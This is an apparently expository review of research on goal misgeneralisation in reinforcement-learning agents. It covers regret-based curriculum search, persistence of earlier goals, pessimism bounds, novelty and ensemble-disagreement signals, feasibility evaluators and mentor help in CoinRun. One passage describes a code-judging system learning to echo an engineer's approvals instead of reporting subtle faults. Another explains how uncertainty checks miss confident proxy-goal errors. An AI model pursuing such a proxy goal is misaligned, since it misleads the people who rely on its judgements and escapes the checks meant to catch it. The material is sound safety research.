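The experiments used three gridworlds modelled on the earlier games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third had three keys and ten chests in ordinary levels, and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

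Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws levels at random from the fixed mix. The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those. One of them, robust prioritised level replay, can only reuse levels it has already drawn from the mix. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels it keeps, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could make new versions of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

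Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy in the corner maze and the keys game unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents that generalised correctly at 1%, and some methods did so at lower shares. ACCEL did best when a separate program solved each level to calculate exact regret values. It was then highly robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels much more often than chance would, which explains most of their advantage.

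The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to train, because they use extra runs to evaluate levels. With more training in the dish world, domain randomisation eventually overcame the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, it was less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

No single percentage of distinguishing data is safe for every task. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would have been too little for domain randomisation in the corner maze. A modest change to the agent's input can also alter how much is needed. In the dish world, the input repeated the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small percentages.

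Each regret-based method still learned the proxy when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold, except ACCEL with exact regret values, which failed only when there were no such levels. The researchers also tested agents trained in the corner maze on one layout, with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents from the better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some still failed to reach it in certain positions.

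The clearest failure was in the keys game, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's own results. The estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its latest return there. If the best possible return is 2.5 but the agent's highest and latest returns are both 1, the true regret is 1.5 but the estimate is 0, so the search discards a level the agent still needs to train on. Because there were few chests to find, the agent rarely got high returns by chance, and ACCEL's ability to edit levels made the problem worse.

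### Estimating regret in larger worlds

Calculating exact regret requires finding the best possible return, which takes a lot of computation even in small games. For each keys level, the researchers' program had to compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the keys and open the chests. *TRACED* (2025) points out that the calculation is infeasible in complex domains. Its estimate adds a learned model's error in predicting what happens next in a level. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate performed better, especially in larger environments. But both papers aim to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels, and better capability scores do not establish that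 an agent has learned the right goal.

Some methods avoid estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. Learnability could be a poor way to detect a proxy goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese elsewhere, so p and learnability are both 0, although regret is at its maximum. If the mouse bumped into the cheese in 10% of attempts, learnability would rise to 0.09, still well below its maximum of 0.25. It is not yet known whether selecting levels by learnability prevents goal misgeneralisation in practice.

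### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train an agent in stages, so training meant to correct its goal may come after training that taught a different one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier stages affect later goals. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object, and others on one and then another. The main analysis covered 108 such training pipelines. Brown and Young tested each trained agent in 276 unfamiliar environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes.

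The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. One score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's comparisons, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the rest. Training did not require this consistency, because it never rewarded choosing one unfamiliar object over another.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept valuing features of earlier goals, so one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more and crosses much less than an agent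 trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and each stage adjusts those values until the current goal reaches a target. In the simplest version, the colour and the shape share any shortfall equally. Suppose the target is 1 and all values start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.5 and diamond 0.5. If the second stage trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 0.5, so training adds only another 0.5, leaving red at 0.75 and cross at 0.25. Diamond stays at 0.5, twice the value of cross, the current goal's shape. Reversing the stages leaves cross at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. If the two goals share no feature, the order makes no difference, which matches what the researchers observed.

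The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. It has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred, excluding near-ties.

| Version of the model | Correct predictions |
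|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% |
| No effect of one feature on another | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 77.3% |

The last goal alone therefore predicted the agents' behaviour much less accurately than the whole training history did, and the order of the stages added little overall. These percentages come from the same agents used to fit the model, but its error rose by only about 1% when the researchers held out a quarter of the pipelines. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents far better than chance. On a stricter measure, which ignores runs where the agent reached neither object, the full model's accuracy was 79.0%.

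This suggests that a corrective stage can teach a new goal without removing the old one. When the second stage contains only the new object, it never penalises an agent for preferring the old object, much as the original CoinRun levels never penalised running to the end. In Brown and Young's model, training with an unrewarded object in view lowers the value of features unique to that object. Mazes with both the old and new goals should therefore help, although the analysis does not examine that case separately. The evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one simple maze task, with one or two stages and a single training run per pipeline, so it does not show how strongly early goals persist in larger systems.

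### What the search cannot reach

One objection to more varied training is that designers must know which situations separate the goal from the proxy. If they knew that the mouse would learn to seek the corner, they could move the cheese. Proxies that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Regret-based search partly addresses this, because it needs only a reward and a supply of levels. High regret can expose a corner-seeking mouse even if nobody has considered the corner as a possible goal.

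However, the designers still decide what can vary. When training began with no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's edits could not create any, the agents learned the proxy. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the failure from the same starting point, and they did not have to specify that the corner was a proxy.

If a simulator can place the goal on any square of the two-room world but always colours it red, an agent that seeks red squares gets the full reward in every level the simulator can produce. Its regret is zero in all of them, so even a perfect adversary cannot find a level where the agent does badly. But the agent may ignore the real goal if that goal is green.

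Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this limit. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every available training situation but very different ones elsewhere. If the training method does not favour some agents over others when all perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. A helpful inductive bias could still favour the intended goal, but no amount of practice in the available training situations can rule out failure.

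Training on the right situations is also not enough if the feedback in them is wrong. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code works. These predictions differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An adversary could generate plenty of such code, but the engineer would approve it and the system would be rewarded for agreeing. Regret calculated from those labels would be zero for a system that copies the engineer and high for one that reports the faults, so the search would reinforce the wrong goal.

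An agent can also learn from new situations without any feedback about reward. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the usual levels, then continued to learn without reward information in levels where the coin was elsewhere. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the intended goal. This approach removes the need for a correct reward in those later levels, but the agent must still encounter them while it can learn from them.

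## Can an agent tell when its estimate should not be trusted?

An agent can often detect that it has little data about a situation and act more cautiously there. One way is pessimism, which means choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range in which the option's true value probably lies. Suppose an agent has tried one option 400 times, with an average reward of 10, and another only four times, with an average of 12. If single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 4, the 95% ranges are 9.6 to 10.4 for the first option and 8.1 to 15.9 for the second. An agent that compares averages would pick the second option, but a pessimistic agent picks the first because 9.6 is higher than 8.1. For distances, where smaller is better, a pessimistic agent compares the upper ends of the ranges instead.

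Jiang and Xie give a short proof that this limits the damage. Write R for an option's true reward, L for its lower bound and â for the option with the highest lower bound. If every range contains the true value, then for any other option a,

$$R(a) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a) - L(a).$$

The agent therefore does worse than option a by at most the amount by which the lower bound falls below a's true value. In the example, it can lose at most 0.8 compared with the familiar option. Adding rarely tried options would weaken this guarantee only slowly. The ranges would have to be wider so that all of them probably hold at once, but even for 10,000 options they would need to be only about 2.3 times as wide.

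### What pessimism needs and what it costs

The same reasoning applies to whole policies. Let J be a policy's expected return, π̂ the policy that pessimism selects, n the number of recorded transitions and V_max the largest possible return. Jiang and Xie show that for any policy π,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi}{n}},$$

up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidate policies and value functions. Only the coverage ratio of π appears on the right. Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage, and it is much weaker than all-policy coverage. In the tree-shaped world with 1,048,576 endpoints, no dataset can cover every policy. But if a tenth of the recorded runs end at one good endpoint, the ratio for the policy that goes there is only 10, and with enough data a pessimistic agent can do almost as well as that policy. If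 the data leave out the best endpoint, the guarantee still applies to the best endpoint that they cover well.

Pessimism makes the agent pass over good options that are unfamiliar. If the rarely tried option really is worth 12, the pessimistic agent gives up 2 points every time it chooses. After 100 trials with the same average, that option's lower bound would be 11.2 and the agent would switch, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot run those trials. Agents that can collect new data often use the opposite rule, optimism, and choose the option with the highest upper bound. In the example, they would try the second option, because 15.9 is higher than 10.4, and soon learn its true value.

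A lower bound is harder to calculate for a long task than for a single choice, because the coverage ratio depends on where a policy leads, which the agent does not know in advance. Jiang and Xie describe a method that avoids this problem. It keeps every value function that fits the data about equally well and scores each policy by the lowest return any of them predicts. If functions that fit the two-room data put a goal in the other room 2, 10 or 40 steps away, the agent plans for 40. The method works only if the correct function is among the candidates. If all of them put the goal 2 or 3 steps away, the agent will trust a shortcut that does not exist.

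Another method subtracts a margin of error from the value of each state and action in every round of training. Jiang and Xie give linear regression as the standard case in which theory supplies such margins. For deep networks, engineers use rougher signals of uncertainty.

### Density and novelty

Disagreement within an ensemble, which graph planners and reward learners already use, is one such signal. An agent can also estimate how common a situation is in its data. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, do this for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and practises inside a world model. They reduce the predicted reward r̂ whenever the action a and the predicted next state s′ form a rare combination:

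$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda \tanh\big(\max(\tau - \log p(s',a),\,0)\big).$$

Here p is the estimated density, τ is the threshold below which a combination counts as rare, and λ is the largest possible penalty. The penalty is zero for a combination above the threshold, 46% of λ at half a unit below it, and more than 99% of λ at three units below it.

Tumay and colleagues compared five kinds of density estimator, including diffusion models and a simple estimator that measures closeness to recorded examples. Better detection of rare combinations generally led to better policies when the dynamics were stable, but a poor density estimate with a conservative penalty tended to do better when they were uncertain. The method outperformed earlier ones on benchmarks with sparse data. On a medical dataset where cases of insufficient treatment were rare, it improved clinical measures and its reward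 remained competitive.

They also prove a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the proof assumes that the world model is accurate wherever the density is high, and that a single limit on the reward model's error holds for all states and actions. In the outer room that McKinney and colleagues studied, that limit would have to be as large as the false rewards, which would make the guarantee very weak.

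Random network distillation measures novelty without estimating a density. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a network with fixed random weights and a second network that trains to reproduce the first's outputs on the states the agent visits. The second network's error should be low on familiar states and higher on states unlike any it trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, the second network trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was lower when the mixture contained more examples of the digit.

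The digit test suggests that ordinary training does not produce a network that matches the random one everywhere, though a sufficiently powerful training method could, which would remove the signal. The size of the error is still hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it is not a visit count, and that how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on the details of training. Agents usually add the error to their reward to explore. According to *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), their value functions then learn to predict how much novelty lies ahead. A pessimistic agent could subtract the same quantity.

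All these checks depend on their inputs. In the two-room world, an agent may know every square well but have almost no data on trips between rooms. A novelty detector that receives one square at a time would not flag such a trip. If it received the start and goal together, it would flag the trip, but it would also flag trips that TD learning had stitched together correctly.

### When every network gives the same wrong answer

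Suppose three networks have all learned the map distance, which ignores the wall. For a trip that really takes 10 steps, they predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The average squared error of such an ensemble splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average prediction} - \text{truth})^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Here the squared bias is 64 and the variance is 0.007. Disagreement measures only the variance, so it is low even though the prediction is wrong by 8 steps. A cautious planner that takes the largest of the three distances would still get only 2.1. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help.

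Networks that share an architecture and a dataset tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble with highly correlated members gives a low uncertainty estimate even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, demonstrate this on a curve that is hard to learn in one region. The ensemble missed the curve there, yet its members barely disagreed. Their estimates of the noise in the data also included much of their own error, although that region had almost no noise.

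Disagreement between models can also be too large or too small because of the random values their weights start from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses linear models with more weights than training examples. Training leaves some combinations of weights at their starting values, so the models' disagreement on unfamiliar inputs depends on the spread of those values. Halving the spread cuts the variance between predictions to a quarter, even though the data are just as informative.

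Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three copies of a world model that predicts how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it, then measured how well disagreement among the copies tracks physical errors. The model works with the outputs of a fixed image network, so they trained a separate readout to convert its predictions into block positions. On familiar data, disagreement was a fairly good guide to the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the model used its own predictions as input, as it does during planning, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

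Khan and Šiljak then changed the agent's environment during 200 test runs. The table gives each quantity relative to an identical run without the change. "Surprise" is the difference between the image network's representations of the predicted and observed next images.

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
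| Sudden shove to the block, at that step | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level, more than any physical change did.

A small classifier could often detect the slippery floor from the same three frames that the world model received. But the world model made almost no use of the block's motion. When the researchers replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, its prediction error changed by at most a few percent. All the training data had the same friction, so learning how friction affects the block would have done little to improve the model's predictions during training. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more diverse ensemble would help, although they did not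 test one. They recommend models that infer the dynamics from recent motion, and alarms based on surprise.

The results come from one task, and the three copies were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. However, the published model ignored motion in the same way. Surprise is also limited as a warning because the agent can calculate it only after acting.

### Targets that no agent could reach

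Some planners use a generator, a network that proposes states for the agent to aim for. Zhao and colleagues divide these proposed targets into three classes and train an evaluator to reject targets the agent cannot reach.

| Class of target | Example | Correct distance | Training examples that teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A free square | Finite | States from the same episode, and from other episodes for distant targets |
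| Not a real state | An agent surrounded by lava | Infinite | The generator's own proposals |
| Real but unreachable from here | Being without the sword after picking it up | Infinite | States from other episodes of the same task |

Relabelling only with states the agent later reached gives the network no examples of unreachable targets. If the network estimates that an agent with the sword is five steps from a state without it, no training example contradicts that estimate, however many episodes the agent collects. Some methods also relabel with earlier states from the same episode, which adds a few unreachable targets, but they still leave out states from other episodes and states that do not exist.

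The evaluator learns with a form of TD learning. For a step from state s to state s′ and a target g, the update is

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g),$$

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the target, and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without matching it. For an impossible target, no transition ever arrives, so each update adds another step and the estimate keeps rising. Nobody has to label targets as possible or impossible.

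The network outputs D as a histogram of arrival times, similar to the bins that Eysenbach and colleagues used. In the experiments it had 16 bins, with the last covering arrivals that take 16 steps or more. Suppose the histogram gives a 60% chance of arrival after three steps, 30% after four and 10% in the last bin. The chance of arriving is then 60% within three steps and 90% within four, so one network can serve planners with different time limits. An impossible target should have all its probability in the last bin, but so should a real target 30 steps away, so the number of bins limits how far ahead the evaluator can tell real targets from impossible ones.

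The update rule works only on targets that appear in training, so Zhao and colleagues add two relabelling strategies. The first, *generate*, takes targets from the planner's own generator, which exposes the evaluator to the impossible states the planner will later consider. The second, *pertask*, takes states from any recorded episode of the same task. For example, it can pair an agent that picked up the sword first with a state from an older episode where the agent had only the shield. Nearby targets from the same episode are the most useful for learning accurate short distances, so the standard mixture takes 50% of its targets from the same episode and 25% from each of the new strategies.

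Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator in eight sets of experiments, four of them with planners that choose subgoals while acting. In the main set, agents trained on 50 gridworld tasks, each on a 12-by-12 grid, for 1.5 million steps, then faced new tasks with various amounts of lava. About 3% of the generator's targets were not real states, and about 5% were real but unreachable. At those rates, a planner that considered 30 independent candidates would have a 92% chance of encountering at least one infeasible target.

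The first planner, Skipper, builds a graph from the generated states. Over 20 training runs, the evaluator greatly reduced both Skipper's errors about infeasible targets and how often it chose them, and improved its performance on the new tasks. The second planner, LEAP, searches for a single chain of subgoals, so one infeasible subgoal makes the whole plan infeasible. LEAP failed so often in the 12-by-12 world with the sword and shield that the researchers used an 8-by-8 version instead. The evaluator also helped LEAP, more so in a simpler world without the sword and shield.

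The best mixture of training targets depended on the world and the planner. In the world with the sword and shield, Skipper did best with states from other episodes and no generated targets. In the simpler world, where every real state stays reachable until the episode ends, generated targets helped more.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Dyna, a method that trains a value function on imagined transitions. Their version ignored any transition whose next state had less than a 5% estimated chance of being reachable in one step, and its performance improved significantly. When they added the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more advanced agent that plays Atari games, the gains were negligible after 100,000 steps. They suggest that DreamerV2's internal representation needs longer to settle, but they lacked the computing power to test this. The strong results therefore come from small gridworlds, where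 a program can check whether two states match exactly. For DreamerV2, the researchers had to build an approximate test for matching internal states.

In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that rejecting infeasible targets reduces both capability failure and goal misgeneralisation. To judge a target correctly, the evaluator must estimate whether and how the agent could reach it, which is part of being capable. A planner with fewer false beliefs about what it can reach is also less likely to favour and pursue a bad target.

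The first half of the argument fits the experiments well, but the second half holds only when the agent cannot reach the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent can easily reach the end of the level, so this wrong goal would pass even a perfect feasibility check. The experiments measured infeasible targets and task success, and did not include a proxy goal that the agent could reach.

### Confident errors in familiar-looking states

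The other checks can also miss a proxy goal that the agent can reach. The CoinRun agent reached the end wall in thousands of training levels, so a pessimistic agent would have plenty of evidence that going there leads to reward. A level with the coin in the middle differs from a training level by only a few pixels, so its estimated density could remain high. An ensemble of critics would disagree only if some had learned to value the coin. Networks with the same architecture and training levels may all learn to value the end wall, as the critic that Langosco and colleagues studied did.

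In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could recognise when it needed help. They trained the agent on the usual levels, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever a measure of the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose the action. Five of the measures used the first agent's probabilities for its possible actions. For example, it could ask for help when its most likely action had a much lower probability than was usual in training.

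Help improved the results even when the agent rarely asked for it. But with these five measures, the agent seldom asked when it reached the coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. The signal usually came after the mistake, as surprise did in the block-pushing task.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a network trained to recognise observations unlike those from training. It did a little better than the action measures when it received the raw image, and clearly better when it received the agent's internal features. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the action measures. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had missed the coin.

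To find out what a good strategy looks like, the researchers trained two further networks on the levels with misplaced coins. Each learned when to hand control to the second agent, and both far outperformed the other methods. The network that received the raw image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The network that received the first agent's internal features did so 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

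Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, so a check based on those features is unlikely to detect that the coin has moved. The raw image contains the coin, and one of the new networks learned to respond to it. But that network needed training on levels with misplaced coins, and including such levels in the original agent's training would have largely prevented it from learning the wrong goal.
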